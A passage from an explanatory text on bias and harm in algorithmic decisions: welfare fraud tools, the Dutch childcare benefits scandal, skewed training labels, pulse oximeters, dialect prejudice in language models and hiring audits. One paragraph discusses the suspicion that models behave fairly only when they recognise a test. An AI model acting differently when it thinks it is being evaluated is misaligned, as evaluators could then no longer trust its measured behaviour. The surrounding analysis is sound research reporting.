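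Fearnley and colleagues assign economic harms to "ethical AI", a broader category than safety. Safety would therefore include a mother's despair at a wrongful demand for €40,000 but not the debt itself, which is an odd division for someone who depends on benefits. Their practical objection hardly applies to the debt, because its date, amount and debtor are recorded. It does not fully apply to discrimination either, because an analyst can compare how often a system selects members of different groups, as Bommasani and colleagues did for the hiring games.

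A safety analysis should probably cover any kind of harm that an analyst can trace to what the system did. That would include wrongful debts, detentions and refusals. It would mostly exclude a gradual loss of faith in democracy, which could be worse than any of them but would need a different kind of study.

### A tool that is 89.7% accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 30 of them have cheated. A tool flags 80% of the cheats and, by mistake, 10% of the honest applicants.

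| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Honest | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 24 cheats and 873 honest people, so its accuracy is 89.7%. But of the 121 people it flags, 97 are innocent, which is four in five. Honest applicants outnumber cheats by 32 to one, so even a small percentage of them is a large group. In general, the share of flagged people who are innocent is

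f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp)

where *p* is the share of applicants who cheat (the *base rate*), *s* is the share of cheats whom the tool flags, and *f* is the share of honest applicants whom it flags. If one applicant in nine cheated, the same tool would flag as many cheats as innocent people. With 30 cheats in 1,000, it could achieve this only by wrongly flagging about 2.5% of honest applicants instead of 10%.

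A base rate of 3% is realistic. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a council representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% when it objected to a proposed detection tool.

Accuracy is also a poor way to choose between tools. A program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 30 cheats. Whether the agency should prefer the tool that flags 121 people depends on how the harm of flagging an honest person compares with the harm of missing a cheat.

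### What a false positive costs

The tool wrongly flags about four people for each cheat it catches. If catching a cheat saves €4,000 and nothing else matters, the tool does more good than harm only when each wrongful flag costs less than about €990.

The agency can work out the €4,000 from its own accounts, but not the harm done by the false positive. If a flag means that a clerk reads the form again, the clerk loses a few minutes. If the agency suspends payments while it investigates, an innocent applicant may borrow at high interest, lose her childcare place or give up her job. The agency's file will show only that payments stopped in March and resumed in June, so somebody has to ask her what happened in between. Other records, such as a register of debts, might contain part of the answer, but officials would think of looking there only if they already knew that debt was a likely consequence.

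### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

From 2005 the Dutch state paid part of parents' childcare costs, with a larger share for those on low incomes, and parents had to pay the rest. The tax authority's benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, ran the scheme, paying in advance and checking afterwards.

In December 2009 one of the office's employees argued in a memo that parents who did not pay their whole share were entitled to nothing. Part of the argument was a calculation. If childcare costs €1,000 and the state pays 90%, the parents' share is €100. If they never pay it, the childcare has cost only €900, so the state should have paid 90% of that, or €810. The parents' share is now €90, which they have not paid either, so the cost falls again, and so on towards zero.

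This reasoning works only for parents who paid none of their share. By the same arithmetic, parents who had paid €50 of the €100 would have kept €450, half their benefit. The state's lawyer advised the office to judge each case individually, but also thought it defensible to cut the benefit to zero first and let parents prove their costs afterwards. The office decided to cut it to zero for anyone who could not prove they had paid in full.

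A clause in the benefits law made this much worse by requiring recipients to repay any reclaimed amount "in its entirety". Both the office and the highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, took this to leave no room for discretion. Parents who could not account for a small part of their costs therefore had to repay everything, sometimes more than €100,000, although they had spent most of the money on childcare. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers about the inquiry, lists a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature among the mistakes that led to full repayment.

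In October 2012, some officials warned the responsible state secretary, Frans Weekers, that many parents in a case involving one childminding agency would have to repay once or twice their annual salary. That December he approved a plan to reclaim only the unpaid share. But the court then upheld full recovery, the social affairs ministry would not change the rules, and the office started collecting in June 2013.

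### The risk model and nationality

The risk model came after the rule. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Within days, officials decided to speed up work on the model, which the consultancy Deloitte was helping them develop. They finished it and put it into use over a long weekend, from 27 to 30 April, without assessing its effect on data protection.

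The model scored applications, and staff examined those with high scores by hand. According to the Tweede Kamer, experienced employees had suggested the indicators, and nobody tested beforehand whether they predicted anything. The indicators for childcare benefit included income, being single and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which shows whether the person is likely to have immigrated. Non-Dutch nationality also raised the score until October 2018. Parents do not need to be Dutch to receive the benefit, so this had no good justification. In 2021 the data protection authority imposed a €2.75 million fine, partly for this use of nationality, which it called discriminatory. The inquiry did not investigate what officials had intended by it.

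An internal memo from 2010 included a sample scoring table that assigned 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one. The table was an example for an earlier selection method and was not part of the 2013 model.

The office also used a simpler filter that selected everyone who applied for more than €20,000 a year. The tax authority had borrowed it from its checks on businesses. The filter selected the poorest parents, because they received the largest reimbursements. In the highest-ranked group, 82.3% had a household income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the rest, and 86.9% were single, compared with 14.0%.

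The accuracy of the risk model is unknown. The inquiry could not reconstruct how it worked because the finance ministry did not supply the model or the results of its runs. Even a good accuracy figure would have been misleading. The model was meant to find applications with errors, though the office later used it against fraud. Flagging a form that lacked a signature would therefore count as correct, even if bailiffs later seized the family's furniture.

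### Appeals that failed

The office was supposed to answer parents' objections to its decisions within six weeks, but it sometimes took eighteen months and often stopped paying in the meantime. Many files were incomplete, and officials regularly decided objections without hearing the parents. When the office was about to miss a savings target of €25 million a year, it put 2,000 more recipients through intensive checks and moved staff from the department that handled objections to carry them out.

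The courts did not correct this. The tax authority regularly told judges that parents would get a personal payment plan, even though they did not qualify for one. The Rotterdam district court departed from the all-or-nothing rule several times, but the Council of State overturned its judgments every time. The Council gave up the rule only in October 2019. Since it did so under the same law, the inquiry concluded that judges could have been more lenient all along.

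### What a better model would have changed

| Part of the system | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected applications for checking, with a higher score for non-Dutch applicants |
| Benefits office | Demanded excessive proof, stopped payments and treated a small shortfall as no entitlement |
| Parliament and ministers | Passed a law without a hardship clause and kept it |
| Judges | Upheld full repayment until 2019 |

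The model cannot have caused the first large demands for repayment, which date from 2008 to 2010. With an accurate and unbiased model, the rule would still have ruined families over small errors, though fewer of them might have been immigrants or single mothers. If officials had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents could not account for, non-Dutch parents would still have suffered discrimination, but most would have owed manageable sums. The model mainly influenced who came under scrutiny, while people and the law determined what happened to them next.

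### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301. The average award was about €40,400, and payments under the main scheme had passed €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). These figures cover parents whom the authorities treated wrongly over childcare benefit, whether or not the model had flagged them.

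The scheme is in effect an official estimate of what a wrongful decision costs. It adds 25% of the disputed amount for material damage and €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. Many parents say this is too little. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 had claimed further damages, which can include medical costs, lost income or the loss of a home. The ministry expects about 26,000 such claims, and not all will succeed.

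Parents' own accounts also seem to have changed the count of victims. Officials recognised about 14,740 parents as victims after a fuller assessment, having not recognised them in a first check. In the fuller assessment, officials had more time and information, and parents could tell their story. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to the stories.

The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that the scheme had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), state secretary Sandra Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the old records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. But she refuses to reassess the cases because this would cause parents great anxiety, so the dispute will probably remain unresolved. The dispute illustrates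 why affected people's testimony is harder to rely on once money depends on it. Before officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule, when no compensation was at stake, they could have asked parents what a sudden demand for full repayment would do to them.

The government aims to compensate everyone financially by the end of 2027. Palmen admits that the system for further damages was not equipped for so many claims. One committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish its queue, so the ministry is moving parents to faster procedures.

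### Do elected bodies already represent affected people?

In a democracy, analysts may seem not to need to consult affected people separately. Parliament has to weigh the interests of honest claimants against those of taxpayers, and voters can remove its members. A panel of claimants has no such mandate and may represent only those with the time to attend.

The Dutch record gives this objection some support. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the scandal would not have come to light without persistent members of parliament and journalists. Some members had identified the flaws in the legislation early, but ministers often wrongly reassured them.

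However, representation did not prevent the harm. Parliament passed the benefits law without a general hardship clause, although the Council of State, which also advises on legislation, had urged one. Members drafted an amendment to add the clause but never put it to a vote. The inquiry committee, made up of members of parliament, concluded that a majority of parliament had failed in their duties and that politicians and journalists had pushed for harsher measures against fraud.

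Parliament also decided less than the objection implies. It voted on the law, but an employee's memo introduced the all-or-nothing reading, and staff chose the model's indicators in a weekend. Parents without Dutch nationality had higher scores for that reason, and they could not vote in national elections.

The objection is a convincing reason not to let affected people decide in parliament's place, but they should still be asked how a decision would harm them. Dienst Toeslagen could have shown a draft repayment letter to a few dozen parents before sending any, and reported their answers to the members of parliament who had to decide whether to keep the law.

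## How human prejudice enters the data

The Dutch risk model gave non-Dutch parents higher scores because officials had chosen nationality as an indicator. A model can also treat a group worse without such a rule, because it learns from records that people made. Some of those people were prejudiced, meaning that they judged others worse for belonging to a certain group. Others neglected a group, for example by designing a device without checking that it worked on everybody. Prejudice and neglect can cause the same harm, but they need different remedies, because a hospital can buy a better device but an employer cannot redo twenty years of hiring.

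### Past decisions used as labels

A company that wants software to pick promising applicants may train it on past choices by the company's recruiters. The training labels then record whom the recruiters called back, not who would have done the job well. If the recruiters preferred White applicants, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce that preference and score 100% for accuracy.

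Economists have measured this preference by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments. In the first, published in 2004, applications with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In the second, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Amazon's hiring software as a tool that learned from past hiring data and made existing biases worse.

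Deleting names does not solve the problem, because other details can also reveal a person's race or ethnicity. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. The schools and addresses on a CV probably reveal more.

A model can also exaggerate the bias in its labels. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

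The extra bias came from inconsistent answers. When the researchers used correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "sad", the network's bias stayed at three percentage points. When they used random labels, with 53% still "sad", it classified every set as sad. If the labels contain no other pattern, the best guess is always the more common answer. A model may therefore exaggerate prejudice most where past decisions were otherwise inconsistent, as decisions from job interviews could well be.

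### Groups that are watched more

Inspectors can record violations only among the people they check. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, break a rule. An agency can afford 500 checks and, perhaps because of an old prejudice, makes 400 in group A and 100 in group B. Within each group it picks people at random, and its inspectors make no mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
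| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who break the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Checks | 400 | 100 |
| Recorded violations | 40 | 10 |
| Violations per check | 10% | 10% |

A model that counts recorded violations will rate group A as four times as risky as group B. The agency therefore splits its next 500 checks four to one again, and records another 40 violations in A and 10 in B. After ten rounds the totals are 400 and 100. More data does not correct the error, because every new batch comes from the same uneven split, and each round appears to confirm the prediction.

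The outcome is worse if the agency sends every check to the group with more recorded violations, because it then learns nothing more about group B. Ensign and Friedler (2017) used a mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Dobbe's example of crime-prediction software involved the same loop. According to the *Oxford Handbook* chapter, Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that one such program, PredPol, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. Crime reports from residents can weaken this loop, but Ensign and Friedler found that these reports cannot remove it.

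In the example, the agency could solve the problem by dividing each group's violations by the number of checks on that group. Both groups then have a rate of 10%, so there is no reason to check A more often. Ensign and Friedler's remedy also changes the model's input rather than the model itself.

Dividing recorded violations by the number of checks gives a misleading rate if the inspectors' verdicts are prejudiced. Suppose they wrongly record a violation for 5% of the honest people they check in group A, and for nobody in group B. The 400 checks in A produce 40 real violations and 18 false ones, a rate of 14.5%, while B's rate is still 10%. Making the same number of checks in both groups would not remove this difference. The agency would need someone to judge the cases again without knowing which group each person belongs to.

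The rate of violations found per check is also misleading if inspectors choose whom to check differently in the two groups. If they check members of B only when they strongly suspect a violation, they will find violations in a larger share of those checks, and B will look worse than it is. A city that trains a fraud model on past welfare investigations, as Amsterdam did, therefore needs to know how officials chose whom to investigate as well as what they concluded.

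### Instruments that measure some people worse

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment can affect the result. Martin Tobin and Amal Jubran reported in 1990 that the devices were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients, a finding they discuss in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022). *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a later study of patients whose oximeters showed a fairly safe 92% to 96%. Their true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

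During the covid-19 pandemic, the NHS in England gave people fingertip oximeters to use at home. It advised them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these devices on 903 intensive care patients. The study compared the readings with arterial blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity.

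On average, the oxygen readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, but a small shift matters a great deal near a cut-off. When a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the device could still show more than 94%, a reading that would not have led someone at home to seek help. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The devices also gave fewer false alarms for dark skin, so a single accuracy figure could hide part of the problem. The patients were on ventilators, so the rates may differ for people at home.

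It is less clear how much harm this has done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about how the consequences differ between racial and ethnic groups, but fairly consistent evidence that patients whose low blood oxygen goes unnoticed do worse than other patients.

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, notes that the error affects any AI model that uses oxygen readings. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict whose oxygen will fall below 90%, using oximeter readings as both inputs and labels. For a patient with dark skin, the prediction and the label may both be too optimistic. Because they agree, the hospital's test will count the prediction as correct, and only a blood sample would reveal the mistake.

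The engineers who designed oximeters may not have meant Black patients any harm. But the fault was published in 1990, and hospitals probably would not have accepted it for so long if it had mainly affected White patients.

### Groups missing from the sample

A model usually performs worse on people who are rare in its training data. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives the example of AI that recognises skin diseases. Developers have trained it mostly on images of light skin, and it does worse on darker skin. The dermatologists who label the images are also less accurate on darker skin, so collecting more images of darker skin would not be enough to fix the problem.

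The training data for language models has a similar gap. African American English is a dialect with its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for something that happens habitually. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research that found the dialect in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. Developers cause part of this shortage, because their filters for low-quality or toxic text remove a disproportionate amount of writing in the dialect.

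In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models the same problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, written in standard American English and in African American English. Every model did modestly worse on the dialect versions, by between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points overall. GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the dialect versions when it reasoned step by step. Yang found signs of unequal treatment at several stages of training but did not test whether adding more dialect text would close the gap.

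### Stereotypes in text

More text does not help if it is full of contempt for the people it describes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether language models had absorbed such attitudes. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers:

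1. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard English. "I be so happy when I wake up", for example, became "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects.
2. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", without mentioning race.
3. They compared how probable the model made various continuations, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", for each dialect.

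The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The words the models associated most with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's top associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 22.8% when the defendant used standard English.

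No real court would decide a case this way, so the percentages show that the prejudice exists but not how much it would matter in practice. More worryingly, two possible remedies did not clearly help. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers improved what the models said about African Americans but had no clear effect on how they reacted to the dialect. According to Hofmann and colleagues, developers may be removing the open racism they recognise in text but missing the subtler kind.

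### Have newer models improved?

In hiring, the answer is mostly yes, at least for bias triggered by names. Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to screen applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively White or Black name.

| Who chose | Gap in favour of White names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
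| Human employers, in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (could be chance) |

Every model released since 2024 either had no clear gap or favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues rightly count a preference in either direction as unfair. However, they had only one model from 2023, so they have little evidence of how earlier models behaved.

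*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports a similar result for 17 models. Some cases stated the patient's race and sex, while others only implied them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the paper's larger study survived correction. The evidence is strong for pain ratings but weaker for treatment, because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

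When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names and later asked the model what the request had been for, it usually described a test of fairness or bias. This gives some support to the suspicion that models may behave well only because they recognise a test. But when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, models mentioned such a test unprompted only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no clear bias.

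Other studies do find bias, so the result depends on the models and the question. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The medical details were identical, and no clinical guideline justified the differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

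In recruitment, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. When a job advertisement contained coded language hinting at excluding some groups, the models gave non-White candidates much lower scores, mainly because of an explicit label stating the candidate's group. But explicit labels cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Young and Matthews also used them and found no difference.

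There is less sign of progress on dialect bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested associated speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated the standard English versions as more intelligent, polite and articulate, and the gap mostly grew when both versions were presented together, as could happen when a model ranks job applicants. Retraining one model to score both versions equally reduced some gaps and widened others.

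The three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may be less prejudiced. Yang's results for GPT-5.5 don't show whether they are, because Yang tested how well a model solves problems, not what it assumes about the writer. For now, the improvement is clearest for names, which researchers have used to test for discrimination for more than twenty years. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' suggestion that developers correct the prejudice they know to look for. An employer whose software passes a test with names should also test it with cover letters in different dialects.

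### How people absorb a model's bias

Bias can also pass from a model to the people who use it. Glickman and Sharot gave their biased neural network to 50 new participants, who had classified about half of the faces as sad when working alone. For each of 300 new sets of faces, participants answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own.

The researchers focused on the answers participants gave before seeing the network's. The share of these that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The participants had learned the bias and were applying it on their own. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no similar change. Participants who were told the network was another person still learned its bias, but less of it.

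Glickman and Sharot also tested whether AI-generated images could strengthen a social stereotype. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing some of the generated images, they chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

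Working with an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates of what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly, but they were less aware of its influence.

These were short experiments, and nobody knows how long the effects last. If they last, they weaken the case for human reviewers. A reviewer who has absorbed a model's bias would repeat its mistakes even when working alone, whereas the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could still have judged the next image correctly without help. The biased reviewer's decisions might also become labels for the next model. Glickman and Sharot's main experiment tracked the bias from people to a network and back to people, but did not train another network on those people's judgments, so it does not show how far the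 bias would grow.

### When the difference is real

Groups sometimes do differ, so not every difference in the data is evidence of prejudice. If members of one group break a rule more often, an accurate record will show it, and "correcting" the record would introduce an error. In medicine, such a correction could be dangerous, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

But the record alone cannot show whether a difference is real. The 40 and 10 violations in the earlier example came from two groups that behaved identically. An agency would get the same numbers from 250 checks in each group if 16% of one group and 4% of the other had broken the rule. To tell these cases apart, it needs evidence from outside the record, and the right kind depends on how prejudice might have entered:

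| Possible source of the difference | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Inspectors check one group more | Random checks at the same rate in both groups |
| Past decisions were prejudiced | A second opinion from someone who does not know the person's group, or identical cases under different names |
| An instrument works badly on one group | A better instrument, such as a blood sample |
| The sample contains few members of a group | Separate accuracy figures for each group, from enough people |
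| Text contains stereotypes | The same content in different dialects |

If a difference remains after the relevant tests, it is probably real. But the tests have drawbacks, since random checks take inspectors away from more suspicious cases and bother people nobody suspects.

Even accurate records can reflect past discrimination. Suppose employers have spent years rejecting Black applicants slightly more often than equally qualified White ones. Black applicants will then have less work experience on average. Their CVs record this correctly, and experience may well predict job performance. A model that favours experienced applicants therefore relies on accurate information but still passes on the effects of the earlier discrimination. An experiment that swaps the names on identical CVs cannot detect this, because it gives both applicants the same experience.

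How the employer should respond depends partly on the job. A hospital that needs a surgeon next week has good reason to insist on experience, whatever kept a candidate from gaining it. An employer recruiting trainees has much less reason to do so, and could have the model predict something else, such as how quickly people learn once hired.

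## How human judgement enters modelling choices

Even if an agency had perfect records, its developers would still have to decide how to use them. Developers usually run a training program that searches for the rule with the best result on some measure. People choose that measure and the data the program may use, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, stress. Somebody has to decide:

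1. what the model predicts
2. which features it uses
3. how bad a false positive is compared with a missed case
4. at what score the organisation acts (the threshold)
5. which measure of fairness the results should meet.

An official who adds nationality to a fraud model because he thinks foreigners cheat is prejudiced. A developer who picks a label without realising that it understates one group's needs has made an honest error that a test could reveal. But no test can settle how many innocent people an agency should investigate to catch one cheat, because that is a value judgement. An agency that keeps the software's default settings lets the vendor make that judgement.

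### What to predict: health costs or health needs

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The system worked like this:

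1. The software took a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted the total cost of the patient's care in the current year and turned this into a risk score.
3. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme.
4. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

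At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, a year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

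Both findings are possible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year. All these patients had insurance, but some may have had trouble reaching a clinic or taking time off work, distrusted doctors, or met doctors who treated them worse. Software that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

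To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, and did not move up sicker White patients from below the cutoff. It therefore shows how large the gap was but does not predict what a better model would achieve.

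A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
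| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although the model still did not use race. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Which model a hospital should prefer depends partly on a value judgement about whether the programme should save money or help the sickest patients.

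The original choice of label looks like an honest error. Costs are well recorded, and the programme was partly meant to reduce them. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten leading tools by how well they predicted costs. Kroll and colleagues report that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their proxy hid it. The software would have passed a check of its predictions against costs for each race, so someone had to compare its scores with patients' health to find the bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would also have passed a conventional check of whether it was a valid measure.

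Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working together on a better label for a future version of the product.

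Other researchers have since looked for ways to catch such labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that used the records of only 1,024 patients to identify which of the same three kinds of label introduced the least bias. A hospital could make this comparison before building a full model, but it would find a better label only if it had thought of one to include.

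### Which features to use: the Dutch student grant

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a scoring rule to decide whose living arrangements to check, and the rule scored more than 350,000 students. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the whole rule:

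score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents mostly got more points. The adjustment, of up to 30 points, depended on how long a student had been registered away from home and on discrepancies in the recorded ages. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 20-year-old who lived seven kilometres from her parents got 65 points, so without an adjustment her score depended only on her education:

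| Education | Factor | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vocational | 1.2 | 78 | High risk |
| Higher vocational | 1.1 | 72 | High risk |
| Professional college | 1.0 | 65 | High risk |
| University | 0.8 | 52 | Medium risk |

The rule involved no machine learning and was simple enough to apply by hand. It did not mention ethnicity or nationality. But vocational students and students who lived near their parents were more likely to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Holstege and colleagues sorted the students of 2014 into three clusters using only the features in the rule. In one cluster, 50% of students were high risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In another, 3% were high risk and an estimated 10% had a non-European background.

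It is less clear whether the people who wrote the rule were prejudiced. The education minister said in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) that investigations had not found direct discrimination, but that the ministry and DUO had been careless in designing and maintaining the checks. The consultancy PwC found that DUO had no substantive grounds for several parts of the selection model, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer. DUO's own research later found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse of the grant was too weak to justify the education factor, according to a second set of Tweede Kamer answers.

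Others judged DUO more harshly. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and did consider this direct discrimination. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the profiling racial discrimination and the design process "prone to prejudice". Whatever the designers intended, they gave vocational students more points than university students without good evidence, and a prejudice about who cheats could easily have taken the place of that evidence.

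DUO's staff used the scores to select students for investigation, and their choices were also unequal. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports official statistics showing that even among students with low scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. Replacing the scoring rule alone would not have removed this difference.

About 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 students whom inspectors visited had to pay a fine or return money. In one case, a court ruled that DUO could not use its evidence because discriminatory selection had made that evidence unlawful. The government responded with a plan to reverse all the fines and repayments (Tweede Kamer, 2024). In the *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages. DUO is to offer €2,000 plus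 interest to students it penalised and €500 to those it only visited. The minister expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and accepts that some of the money will go to students who did cheat.

Removing every feature related to ethnicity could mean removing almost every useful one, and removing information can also make a model less fair. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that uses teachers' letters to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils than for equally able White ones, a model can correct for this only if its inputs include each applicant's race. The law may forbid this use of race, and including race does not always help. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that whether to include it depended on the type of model.

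### Weighing the errors and setting the threshold

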